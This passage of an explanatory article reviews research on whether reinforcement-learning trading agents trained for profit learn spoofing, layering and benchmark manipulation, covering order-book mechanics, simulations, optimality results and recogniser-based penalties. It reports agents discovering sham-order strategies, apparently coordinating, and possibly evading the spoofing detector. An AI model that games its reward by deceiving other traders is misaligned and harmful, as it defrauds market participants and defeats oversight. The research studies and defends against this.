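# Market Manipulation or Legitimate Strategy? Judging the Trading Behaviour That Learning Agents Discover

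## What is spoofing, and how could a trading agent learn it without being told?

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation. The spoofer places orders without wanting them filled, other traders misread those orders as real supply or demand, and the spoofer profits from their reaction. The United States and the European Union prohibit it. In 2020, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases, one of them for a record $920 million, according to Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022).

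Definitions of manipulation depend heavily on intent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, defines it as "intentional or willful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors". That definition fits a market in which people choose the orders, but software increasingly chooses them. Some of that software is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward is trading profit, the program may arrive at a sequence of orders that would count as spoofing if a person had planned it, though perhaps nobody did. Whether to call the result manipulation or a legitimate strategy depends partly on the law and partly on what anyone can tell from the orders.

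### The limit order book

Most exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices, which other traders can see. A trader adds to the list with a limit order, which specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits, and the trader may cancel it at any time before it trades. A market order specifies no price and trades at once against the best offer waiting on the other side.

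The best bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. In a sample order book from Wang, Hoang and colleagues' *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2021), the best ask is 101.03, with 8 shares for sale, and the best bid is 101.01, with buyers for 3 shares, so the spread is 0.02. A market order to buy 10 shares would take the 8 at 101.03 and then 2 more at the next price up, 101.04. The spoof order is an offer to buy 200 shares at 101.00, one step below the best bid, and is far larger than any other order in the book. It is close enough to the best bid for others to notice and just far enough away that it probably won't trade before the spoofer withdraws it.

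Orders at the same price form a queue, and the one that arrived first trades first, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains. The queue gives a spoofer some protection against being filled, even at the best bid, because a large order that arrives last trades only after the orders ahead of it.

A trader who wants to sell can therefore place a market order and get the best bid immediately, or place a limit order at the best ask and get a price higher by the width of the spread, but only if a buyer accepts it. Market makers continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread when both sides trade.

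### Why most orders never trade

*Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) reports that about 97% of orders in US stock markets are cancelled before they trade. Most of these cancellations come from market making rather than fraud.

A market maker's quote is a standing promise to trade at a stated price. When news arrives, the price goes stale, and a faster trader can "pick off" the quote by trading against it before the market maker reacts. So the market maker watches other prices (related securities, or the same stock on another exchange) and replaces its quotes whenever one of them changes in a way that matters. In the model that Khomyn and Putniņš build, each such change produces two messages to the exchange, one for the bid and one for the ask, and each trade produces two more. The expected number of messages per trade is then

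2 + 2 × (relevant changes per trade).

With ten relevant changes for every trade, an honest market maker sends 22 messages per trade. Fragmentation multiplies this number, because market makers often copy their quotes onto several exchanges at once, and a single revision then sends a burst of cancellations across all of them. The average US stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and on ten by 2018.

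A cancelled order alone is therefore very weak evidence of spoofing. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, but guidance from the regulator, the CFTC, allows legitimate, good-faith cancellations (*Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, 2013).

### How a large order moves other traders

Traders look at the book for hints about where the price will go next. A common summary is order-book imbalance, the buy volume minus the sell volume on display, divided by their sum:

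imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

The order book imbalance runs from −1, when nearly all the waiting orders are to sell, to 1, when nearly all are to buy. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, count only the shares at the best bid and best ask, and label a book "buy-heavy" when the imbalance exceeds 1/3. Other versions count several price levels, which matters because spoofers often place their orders a little away from the best price.

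Traders act on this number because, when a large buy order appears and sellers do not respond with more shares of their own, they tend to infer that somebody has good news about the stock, and they buy before the price rises. The effect is visible in the Nasdaq data that Cartea and colleagues collected for April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.176 per second when the book was neutral and 0.525 per second when it was buy-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, averaging 62 shares against 111, so the number of shares bought per second grew less than the number of orders, from roughly 20 to 33. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), a later talk by the same researchers, reports that sell orders were consequently more likely to fill. A sell order at Apple's best ask had a 12.9% chance of filling within one second in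 a neutral book and a 19.1% chance in a buy-heavy one.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well spoofing works. Most of the imbalances in the data were presumably genuine, and a genuine imbalance may coincide with good news that would have brought buyers in anyway, whereas a sham order has no news behind it. Still, traders who respond to the displayed imbalance cannot tell whether it is genuine.

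### The same messages from two traders

Suppose a stock has orders to buy 500 shares at the best bid of $100.00 and orders to sell 500 at the best ask of $100.01. The imbalance is (500 − 500) / 1,000 = 0. One trader owns 100 of the shares on offer and wants to sell them without giving up the spread. The trader adds an order to buy 1,500 shares at $100.00, which raises the imbalance to (2,000 − 500) / 2,500 = 0.6, or strongly buy-heavy. Other traders read this as buying pressure and buy, the 100 shares sell at $100.01, and the trader withdraws the order for 1,500. The trader has earned one cent a share, or one dollar in total, more than by selling immediately at the best bid. Because the gain is so small, spoofing suits a machine that can repeat it all day.

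A market maker could send the same messages. It offers 100 shares at $100.01, and it bids for 1,500 at $100.00 because it wants to rebuild its holding of the stock. Buyers take the 100 shares. A moment later, the price of a related futures contract drops, which makes $100.00 too much to pay for the stock, so the market maker cancels its bid before anyone can sell to it at that price.

| Event in the record | Spoofer's reason | Market maker's reason |
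|---|---|---|
| Order to sell 100 shares at $100.01 | Wants to sell | Quotes the selling side |
| Order to buy 1,500 shares at $100.00 | Wants others to see demand | Wants the shares |
| The 100 shares fill | Goal achieved | Ordinary trade |
| Cancellation of the buy order | The order has done its work | News has made the price stale |

The two traders leave the same visible record, but they would have acted differently without the news. The market maker would have left its bid in place and willingly bought, while the spoofer would have cancelled anyway. An order log can't show this difference because it contains only what happened. A neutral name for such a record is a "spoofing-like pattern", meaning a sequence of orders that looks like spoofing, whatever the reason for it.

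The public sees even less than the table contains, because public market data is anonymous and, as Byrd points out, outsiders cannot link two orders to the same trader. An exchange or regulator with access to trader identities can reconstruct the sequence and check whether it repeats. A trader whose large bids vanish after every small sale, whether or not there is news, looks much more suspicious than one with a single such episode. But this still means inferring purpose from a pattern, which is hard to do well and is a problem throughout the subject. When the CFTC was drafting its guidance, a futures industry group objected that, unless the rules required manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned ones. The industry had an obvious interest in arguing this, but it was right about single episodes like the one above.

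Actual cases can be faster and more elaborate. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which the alleged spoofing took 0.6 seconds. The trader placed a series of large sell orders, which pushed the price down until a genuine buy order filled. The trader then immediately replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, the price rose, and the trader sold at the higher price.

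### Other kinds of manipulation

Spoofers manipulate the market by placing orders that do not trade. Other manipulators spread false information or move the price by buying and selling.

- **Layering** is spoofing with several orders spread over several price levels, so that demand or supply appears deep as well as large. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), which lists indicators of manipulation for EU law, covers layering and spoofing in a single definition.
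- **Wash trading** is trading with oneself, or with a partner in the scheme. Shares appear to change hands, but nobody's ownership or risk really changes, and the market looks busier than it is.
- **Pump-and-dump** means buying an asset, driving its price up, and selling to the people whom the rise attracted. Misleading good news can do the driving, but under the EU definition further buying can be enough.
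- **Benchmark manipulation** is trading in one market to move a reference price, such as a closing price, on which the trader's other holdings depend. The contracts that settle on a reference price are often worth far more than the trades that determine it, so a trader can accept a loss on the trades and recover it many times over on the contracts.
- **Open-market manipulation** consists of real trades at real risk, with no false statement and no sham order. Each trade, taken alone, is exactly what it appears to be.

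The categories overlap, since a pump-and-dump that relies on buying alone is also open-market manipulation. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) set a learning agent to find this kind of manipulation.

### How a reward for profit can lead to spoofing

An RL agent observes its situation, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a number, called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each state.

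Byrd's trading agent has a state made up of a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It can buy at whatever price is available, post an order to buy slightly below the current price, sell what it holds, cancel its open orders, refresh them, or do nothing. Its reward is the dollar gain or loss when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange.

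Training runs the agent through many simulated trading days. Some of the time it acts at random, to discover what happens. Throughout, it keeps an estimate, written Q, of how much total reward follows from taking action *a* in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The factor γ discounts rewards that arrive later. As the estimates improve, the agent increasingly takes the action with the highest Q.

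Spoofing is a sequence of ordinary actions, such as posting a buy order, selling and cancelling, so an agent can do it without having an action called "spoof". Byrd illustrates this with eight actions. An agent buys stock, posts three buy orders below the best bid, sells its stock, and then cancels all three orders. That looks like spoofing, since the buy orders were on display when the sale took place. In a second sequence of the same eight actions, the agent posts one buy order and cancels it, sells stock, posts two more buy orders, buys stock, and cancels both orders. Spoofing cannot explain this sequence, because no buy orders are on display during the sale.

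An agent could easily stumble into the suspicious ordering. Suppose it holds stock and, while exploring at random, posts a large order to buy a little below the best bid. Traders who watch the book raise their own bids, and the agent then sells at a higher price than usual and collects a larger reward. The second term of the formula passes part of that gain back to the earlier step, which raises the estimated value of posting a buy order *while holding stock to sell*, even though the order never traded. If this happens often enough, the agent comes to prefer posting the order to waiting. The agent only has to track which actions earned rewards in which states. It doesn't need a description of spoofing or a representation of what other traders believe.

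A reward based only on profit does nothing to stop this, because it counts a dollar earned by forecasting the price correctly the same as a dollar earned because other traders misread the agent's orders. Spoofing does have some costs for the agent, such as message charges and the occasional loss when somebody trades against an order it should have cancelled. But the agent has no legal penalties to learn from during training because, as Byrd observes, financial regulations often refer to intent, require interpretation, and lead to penalties years after the event. Tsaknaki and colleagues relate the problem to reward misspecification, in which the objective a developer writes down leaves out part of what the developer wants.

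Spoofing is profitable only if other traders use the order book to make decisions. The simulated markets of Wang and colleagues include some traders who ignore the book, and so can't be misled by sham orders, and others who learn from it and are therefore vulnerable. An agent that trained only among traders who ignore the book would gain nothing from sham orders and have no reason to keep placing them. Traders can also be vulnerable because of habits that don't involve the order book. Investors who buy because the price has been rising are predictable, and *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to exploit them.

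The usual way of training agents allows them to learn to spoof, but this doesn't prove that they do. Byrd reports that a simple profit-maximising agent did learn to spoof in simulation.

### Designed, foreseen and unforeseen manipulation

Arguments about manipulation by algorithms often run together three situations that deserve separate treatment.

In some cases a person designs the manipulation and the software carries it out. Perlman (2013) describes the CFTC's settlement with the trader Michael Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, whom the regulator accused of designing an algorithm to place and quickly cancel orders in futures markets. They paid $1.4 million in penalties and gave up another $1.4 million in profits, and Coscia accepted a one-year trading ban. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts. He allegedly used an algorithm to place about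 $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a falling market, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. If the allegations are right, the automation in these cases raises no special puzzle about intent, because a person planned the manipulation.

In a different case, nobody designs the manipulation, but somebody foresees it and lets it run. A developer might train an agent for profit and notice in testing that it keeps posting large orders and withdrawing them just after a small order fills on the other side. The developer understands why this makes money and deploys the agent anyway. The developer never told the agent to spoof, but "the algorithm did it" is still a poor description of what happened. It is less clear whether the developer has the intent that a spoofing charge requires, because the CFTC's guidance excludes merely reckless conduct.

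Finally, an agent may learn to manipulate the market without anyone foreseeing it. Byrd imagines a responsible practitioner who gives an agent ordinary market data, lets it place and cancel orders at various distances from the best price, and hopes it will find a profitable strategy. The strategy it finds is spoofing. Byrd thinks it almost impossible for a human trader to spoof by accident under the US definition, because the human must intend to cancel, but entirely plausible that an agent would arrive at the same conduct without anyone having that intent.

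Manipulation by learning agents has become easier to foresee. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warned in 2021 that algorithms might learn to manipulate markets, the Dutch financial markets regulator gave the same warning in 2023, and researchers have since published several demonstrations in simulated markets. A developer who trains an agent on profit alone today has much less excuse for being surprised than one who did so in 2015. But showing that a developer should have foreseen manipulation does not prove that they did. The orders cannot settle this, because an agent can send the same ones in all three situations. The evidence has to come from the firm's design documents, test results and staff messages about those results, and a developer who never tested for spoofing will have very little of it.

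## Do agents trained only for profit learn to spoof?

Agents trained only for profit do learn to spoof in simulations and mathematical models, provided that other traders react to the order book and the agent can place orders that it may later withdraw. How much this proves depends on how much of the manipulation the researchers built in. Some researchers gave their agent a ready-made spoofing action and asked when using it would be profitable, while others gave it ordinary orders and left it to work out how to combine them into spoofing.

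### Agents that receive spoofing ready-made

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who holds two kinds of futures contract in a rising market and wants the portfolio to reach a target size quickly. The model is a small grid in which each cell represents a level of growth. The trader moves between cells by buying or selling a contract, paying transaction costs each time. An obstacle in one cell represents poor liquidity. Nobody will sell at the trader's price, so an honest buy order goes unfilled and the trader stays in the same cell.

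The trader can buy or sell either contract honestly, do nothing, or use a manipulative version of each honest action. A "manipulative buy" means placing a large sham sell order to lower the price, cancelling it, and then buying at the lower price. In the grid, this moves the obstacle out of the way. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues asked when the manipulative actions beat the honest ones, and what regulators could do about the manipulation. In an illustration that used stock index prices from early 1995, the manipulative strategy outperformed both honest trading and holding the contracts.

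This model provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover spoofing, because the designers built it so that sham orders work and gave the agent an action for placing them. It is better suited to studying incentives, such as how costs or liquidity affect a trader who already knows how to spoof.

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues leave a little more to the learner. Each time their spoofer enters the market, it posts orders to buy 200 units just below the best bid and to sell one unit. It uses RL only to choose the selling price. This is enough to compare how well spoofing works in different markets, but the agent never has to discover that the large order is useful.

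### A learner that finds the sequence itself

Byrd gave the agent no spoofing action. The simulated market contains 1,000 traders who rely on their own estimates of the stock's value, and ten fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. The agent is much faster than any of them. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, compared with at least 21 microseconds for the ten fast traders, so it can usually cancel an order before anyone trades against it.

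Before training an agent, Byrd wrote a spoofer by hand to confirm that spoofing could be profitable in this market. The spoofer buys stock, posts bids slightly below the best bid, and keeps moving them so they stay close to the market without trading. When other traders have raised the price, it sells the stock and cancels the bids.

Byrd then used the spoofer's recorded orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that reads twenty consecutive order messages and scores their resemblance to spoofing from 0 to 1. Its only inputs are whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or to sell. In a test on roughly 520,000 sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. But the task was easy because all the spoofing examples came from versions of the same hand-written program.

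Byrd next tested a restricted learning agent that could only buy at the available price, sell, or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not post and cancel orders, and it earned an average of $405 a day. Byrd then gave another learner all six actions, including posting and cancelling bids, with the same profit-based reward. After ten simulated days of training, it earned tens of thousands of dollars a day, and its average recogniser score was 0.755. A spoofing rule that Byrd had written with the same six actions scored 0.842.

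| Agent in Byrd's market | Recogniser score | Agent's mean daily profit | Mean daily result of a trader who reads the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Profit-only learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
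| Learner with reshaped reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten traders who read the order book, whom Byrd reports separately. The profit-only learner's results are for orders of 2,500 shares. It earned more with orders of 1,500 shares, $120,997 a day, but only $23,644 a day with orders of 750.

The harm to others was much larger than the agent's gain. At 2,500 shares, Byrd's averages imply that the ten traders who read the book lost a total of about $7 million a day. The agent gained less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders, who traded at the distorted prices without manipulating them.

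This is good evidence that a simple learner can find spoofing without instruction, though Byrd's design made it easier to find. The agent's state recorded whether it held stock and whether it had unfilled orders, which is most of the information a spoofing rule needs. Byrd had also already checked that such a rule could be written with the available states and actions. An agent with thousands of possible prices, sizes and delays would have many more strategies to search through.

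### Training the agent not to spoof

Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to discourage spoofing. One is to reshape the reward. When the agent closes a profitable position, the training program reduces its reward according to the score of its last twenty messages:

reshaped reward = reward × (1 − recogniser score)

A $100 profit at the end of a sequence that scores 0.9 therefore counts as only $10, and the agent gains little by repeating the sequence.

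The other method, action reranking, works before the agent acts. The program adds each possible next action to the agent's recent history, and the recogniser scores the result. The program then multiplies the action's estimated value, Q, by (1 − score). An action that would complete a spoofing-like pattern loses most of its estimated value, so the agent rarely chooses it.

Both methods cut the recogniser score by about 90% or more. The agents kept roughly a third of the $61,764, or less than a fifth of the learner's best result, which came at 1,500 shares. They also avoided the profit-only learner's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when sham orders were accidentally filled.

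Byrd concludes that these agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the other traders' results leave some doubt. The corrected agents earned about forty times as much as the honest rule, and a typical trader who read the book lost about fifty times as much to them as in the honest market. Traders who ignored the book gained, as they did under the hand-written spoofer. This pattern of gains and losses looks like spoofing at about half strength.

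The explanation may be innocent, since an agent that can post limit orders has honest opportunities that the restricted learner lacked. But the agents may also have found a form of manipulation that the recogniser misses. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects, and that the experiments equate spoofing with a high score. Hiding the agent's unfilled orders from the other traders would have helped to separate the two explanations, because an honest strategy should earn almost as much when nobody can see its orders.

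### When spoofing is the best available policy

A simulation shows what one algorithm did in one market, whereas Cartea and colleagues asked when spoofing is part of the *optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected reward over time. When it is, any algorithm that finds that policy will spoof, however the algorithm works.

Their agent is a market maker that acts at regular intervals, for example every five seconds. Its state has two parts. One is its inventory, the number of shares it holds, which is negative if it has sold borrowed shares that it must buy back. The other is the condition of the book, which can be buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy according to the order-book imbalance. The agent has seven actions:

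- post a limit order to buy or to sell one share at the best price;
- post a large limit order to buy or to sell at the best price;
- buy or sell one share immediately with a market order;
- do nothing.

Any limit order that hasn't traded by the end of the interval expires. The reward in each interval is

reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

A limit order that fills earns half the spread, because the agent buys below the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, or sells above it. A market order costs half the spread. The second term penalises the agent for holding a position whose value could change, and α (inventory aversion) sets the size of the penalty. Because the inventory is squared, the penalty for holding four shares is sixteen times the penalty for holding one. The agent therefore tends to bring its inventory back to zero.

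Cartea and colleagues assume that at most one share of a large order trades. A large order then has the same chance of filling and the same immediate profit as a one-share order, so its only advantage is that it tilts the book. They also assume that the tilt outlasts the order, because other traders react with a delay and add their own orders on the same side.

They define spoofing as a large buy order followed in the next interval by a limit order to sell, or the reverse, so none of the seven actions is spoofing by itself.

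Their estimates for Cisco shares show why the sequence can be profitable. Suppose the agent holds Cisco shares and the book is sell-heavy. An order to sell has a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds. If it doesn't fill, the agent can try again, with about a 9.0% chance of success because the book may have improved by then. Together, the two attempts have about a 15% chance of success. The agent can instead display a large buy order for the first five seconds. If that makes the book buy-heavy, an order to sell in the next five seconds has a 17.7% chance of filling, so a sale is more likely even though the agent has used half its time. The drawback is an 18.5% chance that the large order buys another share, which earns half the spread but leaves the agent with more to sell.

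The general result rests on how often orders fill in each kind of book. Sell orders must fill most often when the book is buy-heavy and least often when it is sell-heavy, and buy orders must do the opposite. Two further conditions compare the sides of the book:

buy-heavy book: chance that a sell order fills > chance that a buy order fills

sell-heavy book: chance that a buy order fills > chance that a sell order fills

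If all of this holds and a large order reliably tilts the order book, the optimal policy spoofs for some values of α. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may still be optimal in a market that doesn't meet them.

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for six Nasdaq stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) in April 2023, at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The conditions held in all eighteen cases. For Apple at one-second intervals, a sell order had a 19.1% chance of filling in a buy-heavy book, and a buy order 11.8%. In a sell-heavy book, the figures were 10.5% and 22.0%. The effect of imbalance varied a lot between stocks. Compared with a neutral book, buy market orders in a buy-heavy book arrived three times as often for Apple and four times as often for Cisco, but only 14% more often for Tesla. Tesla still met the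 conditions because they depend on which side fills more often, not on the size of the difference.

The theorem shows only that some values of α lead to spoofing, but the simulations suggest that such values aren't unusual. With α at 0.0001 and five-second intervals, a lone market maker that traded Amazon shares and started with no inventory produced about 25 spoofing sequences in 50 intervals.

### Risk tolerance and the spread

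An agent that cares less about inventory risk spoofs more. As α, the agent's aversion to this risk, rises from near zero, the best action for an agent holding shares changes from a small buy order to a large buy order, then to a large sell order, a small sell order, and finally an immediate sale at market. Some of these stages may be missing. The large buy order starts a spoofing sequence, and it appears only when α is fairly low, because an agent that strongly dislikes inventory avoids the risk that the order fills.

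Cartea and colleagues derive a limit on α above which spoofing cannot be optimal. For an agent that holds *q* shares, it is

limit = spread × [(b − s)/2 + 1/m] / [s(2q − 1) + b(2q + 1)]

Here *b* and *s* are the probabilities that a buy order and a sell order fill in the current book, and *m* is the smallest probability of the book moving from one condition to another without a large order. The limit falls as the inventory grows, so an agent with a large position has less room to spoof. The limit is also proportional to the spread, so spoofing disappears if the spread shrinks to nothing. With a tiny spread, the agent can trade immediately at almost no cost and has little to gain from misleading others into filling its limit order.

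An inventory penalty is a natural part of a market maker's reward because it protects the firm from price moves. In this model the penalty also restrains spoofing, and that restraint weakens as the reward gets closer to profit alone.

### When the large order is supposed to fill

In Cartea and colleagues' model, a fill on the spoofer's large order sometimes raises the agent's expected reward, although people usually assume that a spoofer hopes the order won't trade. If the large buy order fills, the agent buys a share at the best bid and can then sell it at the best ask while the book is still buy-heavy. It earns half the spread on each side, and probably sells sooner than it otherwise would.

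They compared the agent's expected reward with and without a fill of its large order when it held two units in a sell-heavy book, at five-second intervals. For Amazon, spoofing was optimal only where the agent did better if the large order filled. For Cisco, it was also optimal at some values of α where the agent did better if the order didn't fill.

The earlier calculation helps explain the difference. In Amazon shares, two honest attempts to sell succeed about 69% of the time, while a single attempt after tilting the book succeeds only 57% of the time. An agent that only wanted to sell a share would therefore sell honestly. The large order is worthwhile in Amazon because it might lead to a profitable round trip, which complicates any definition of spoofing that depends on an intent to cancel.

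*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a later thesis by a co-author of the paper, calls the whole family "quote-based manipulation" and keeps "spoofing" for cases in which the agent does better without a fill. The revised definition also takes account of the agent's position. A large buy order counts as manipulative only if the agent already holds shares, because it then works against the agent's aim of returning to zero. The thesis no longer assumes that a large order always tilts the book, and its revised theorem also requires similar fill rates on the two sides. Microsoft at half-second intervals fails that condition, so the question remains open for that case.

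García Arenas considers the objection that buying at the bid and selling at the ask is what market makers do. García Arenas replies that an honest market maker in this model has no use for a large order, because at most one share of it can trade. This argument holds only inside the model, because in real markets much of a large order may fill, and a market maker may want that. García Arenas also ran simulations in which two units could fill, and the agent still manipulated the book. But when extra units can fill, a large order has an honest use, so its size is weaker evidence of manipulation.

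The main result also held under other changes. García Arenas found manipulation in numerical solutions with a fixed end to the trading period, a price that tended to rise, and three price levels on each side of the book.

### Two learners in the same book

Cartea and colleagues also studied two market makers using learning algorithms, one ten times as averse to holding inventory as the other. Neither could see the other's inventory or send it messages, but both could see the order book. Large orders on the same side made the book unbalanced, while large orders on opposite sides offset each other.

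Each agent first learned its policy as if it were alone. The researchers then tested the two together, either with those policies fixed or after further learning in each other's presence. In Cisco shares at one-second intervals, with both agents starting with four units, the fixed policies produced averages of 14.7 and 12.6 spoofing sequences over 50 intervals. After the agents had learned together, the more risk-averse one produced none and the other 13.0. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one agent lets the other place the sham orders and benefits from the resulting imbalance in the order book. For Amazon and Cisco, the agents' large orders cancelled each other out less than 5% of the time.

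The evidence is less clear on whether a second agent increases the total amount of spoofing. The researchers compare the pairs with a baseline in which each agent trades alone, but their table gives two different averages for the same lone agent with the same starting inventory (9.55 and 7.73 for Cisco at half-second intervals). Some columns may be in the wrong order. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between fixed policies and further learning, which doesn't use the baseline.

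### Why it matters who else is trading

All these results depend on the traders who learn from the order book. The simulations of Wang and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues extend, spell out how a sham order misleads them. Each such trader uses recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at price *p* will trade:

chance = (A + B) / (A + B + C)

*A* is the number of bids at *p* or lower that traded, *B* is the number of offers to sell at *p* or lower, and *C* is the number of bids at *p* or higher that failed. If bids at a high price failed, a lower bid would probably fail too. The trader then chooses the price that best balances its profit against its chance of trading.

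A large buy order that sits unfilled just below the best bid adds to *C*, which reduces the estimated chance of success for every bid at or below that order's price. Traders who use this estimate conclude that they must offer more. As they raise their bids, the market price rises, and the spoofer sells to them.

Byrd's results fit this account, since the traders who read the order book lost money and the others gained. The mathematical model fits it too, because its conditions fail if the chance of a fill doesn't depend on the order-book imbalance. Real markets also appear to have traders who read the book. Cartea and colleagues cite a Dutch regulator's survey in which trading firms reported that their algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with order-book imbalance among the most important.

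If sham orders became common, the imbalance would predict prices less well, and traders might stop relying on it. García Arenas notes that fill rates may shift as others adapt to the algorithm, and may or may not stabilise. The calculations hold fill rates constant at their April 2023 values, so they show that spoofing would have been profitable against the traders active then, but not that it would remain so.

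Liquidity also affects how well spoofing works. Gu and colleagues simulated markets with twelve traders who learned from the order book, twelve who ignored it, one spoofer, and one market maker that posted a ladder of orders on each side of the asset's estimated value. They controlled liquidity by changing how close the ladder started to that value and the spacing between its orders. In the most liquid markets, spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to others. Spoofers there behaved more like ordinary traders. They also needed to return to the market often, because their large orders were more likely to trade if they were slow.

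The likely reason is that the market maker's offers limit how badly the spoofer can mislead other traders. A trader misled into thinking it must pay more can still buy from the market maker at close to the asset's value, so the spoofer cannot charge much above that.

Gu and colleagues report that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that liquidity helps spoofers by letting them trade faster. The two results may be compatible, because liquidity in the grid model determines whether the trader's orders fill, while in the later simulations it also affects the price that misled traders pay. Cartea and colleagues' result on the spread agrees with that of Gu and colleagues, since a narrow spread is a common sign of a liquid market. Evidence from real exchanges is mixed. Cartea and colleagues cite one study in which Korean spoofers favoured smaller companies, and another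 in which spoofers on the Taiwan Futures Exchange favoured heavily traded markets.

### What the models leave unproved

These studies show that an incentive to spoof exists and that a simple learner can follow it, but none of them observed a learning agent spoofing in a real market. Several of their assumptions also make spoofing easier to discover than it might be in practice.

The most important assumption concerns the effect of the agent's own large orders. Cartea and colleagues estimated how quickly orders fill in a tilted book, but assumed that a large order tilts it. When they allowed the tilt to fail, the conditions for spoofing still held for most stocks at failure rates of 20% to 50%, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the conditions held only up to failure rates of 4% to 20%, so a sham order in those stocks would have to work at least 80% of the time.

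Cartea and colleagues point out that experimenting in a live market is expensive, and that firms would realistically do most or all of an agent's training offline. If offline training replays recorded market data, the other traders can't react to the agent's orders, so sham orders earn nothing. The agent could learn to spoof if the firm uses a simulator in which other traders respond, or lets the agent keep learning in the live market. A responsive simulator is also more realistic, so a careful developer would want one for legitimate reasons, such as estimating the agent's market impact.

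The actions available to the agent also matter. In Cartea and colleagues' model, every unfilled order expires after one interval, so the agent never decides to cancel, and one of its available actions is a large order with no honest purpose. Byrd's agent does decide when to cancel, but it chooses from six actions that Byrd had already shown to be enough for spoofing. These small sets of actions are reasonable simplifications, and real trading systems allow all the same actions. But the experiments don't show how often an agent would find spoofing among many more alternatives, some of which might be honest and more profitable.

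The agents in these models also face no fines. If fines were part of the reward, they could easily outweigh the gains from spoofing. In the earlier example, a successful spoof earned one dollar. If each attempt carried more than a one in 1.4 million chance of a $1.4 million penalty, like the one Coscia and his firm paid, spoofing would lose money on average. To include fines in training, a developer would have to simulate them, which first requires a reliable way to recognise the conduct that deserves them.

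## What other manipulative strategies do learning agents find?

Learning agents have also found ways to profit from moving prices with real trades, using only orders they want filled. In simulations, they have traded at a loss to shift a benchmark that a larger contract depended on, and have made money by buying in small amounts and selling in a single large trade. Groups of agents have learned to avoid competing with each other, and one agent may have learned to influence another trader through social media posts. The evidence is strongest for shifting a benchmark and weakest for influencing traders through posts.

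### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Some benchmarks used to settle contracts are not calculated from trades. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark behind more than $300 trillion of loans, relied on banks' reports of what it cost them to borrow, and courts convicted several parties of manipulating it. Regulators and others then pressed for benchmarks calculated from real transactions, which are harder to manipulate because a trader has to trade, and perhaps lose money, to move them. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) studied when manipulating such a benchmark would be worthwhile.

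Their benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money paid in a period divided by the number of shares traded. Suppose 100 shares change hands at $10.00, which is what they are worth, and a trader then buys 20 more at $10.50. The average rises to $1,210 / 120, or about $10.08. The trader has overpaid by $10. But if the trader also holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 1,000 shares, the contract gains $83. With a contract on only 100 shares, it gains $8.33, and the scheme loses money. In general,

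net gain = overpayment × (shares in the contract / shares traded − 1)

so the contract must cover more shares than everyone trades during the whole period. A smaller contract may be enough if the purchases also raise the prices that other people pay.

Shearer and colleagues simulate a market in which ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single asset, one unit at a time, through a limit order book. The asset's true value fluctuates around 100,000, and each trader sees a noisy estimate of it. The ordinary traders use zero-intelligence strategies. Each bids a random amount below its own valuation or asks a random amount above it, and accepts an offer already in the book if it is good enough. They don't use the book to work out what the asset is worth.

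The manipulator can hold at most 10 units of the asset, but its contract covers 40. Its payoff is

payoff = trading profit + *h* × benchmark

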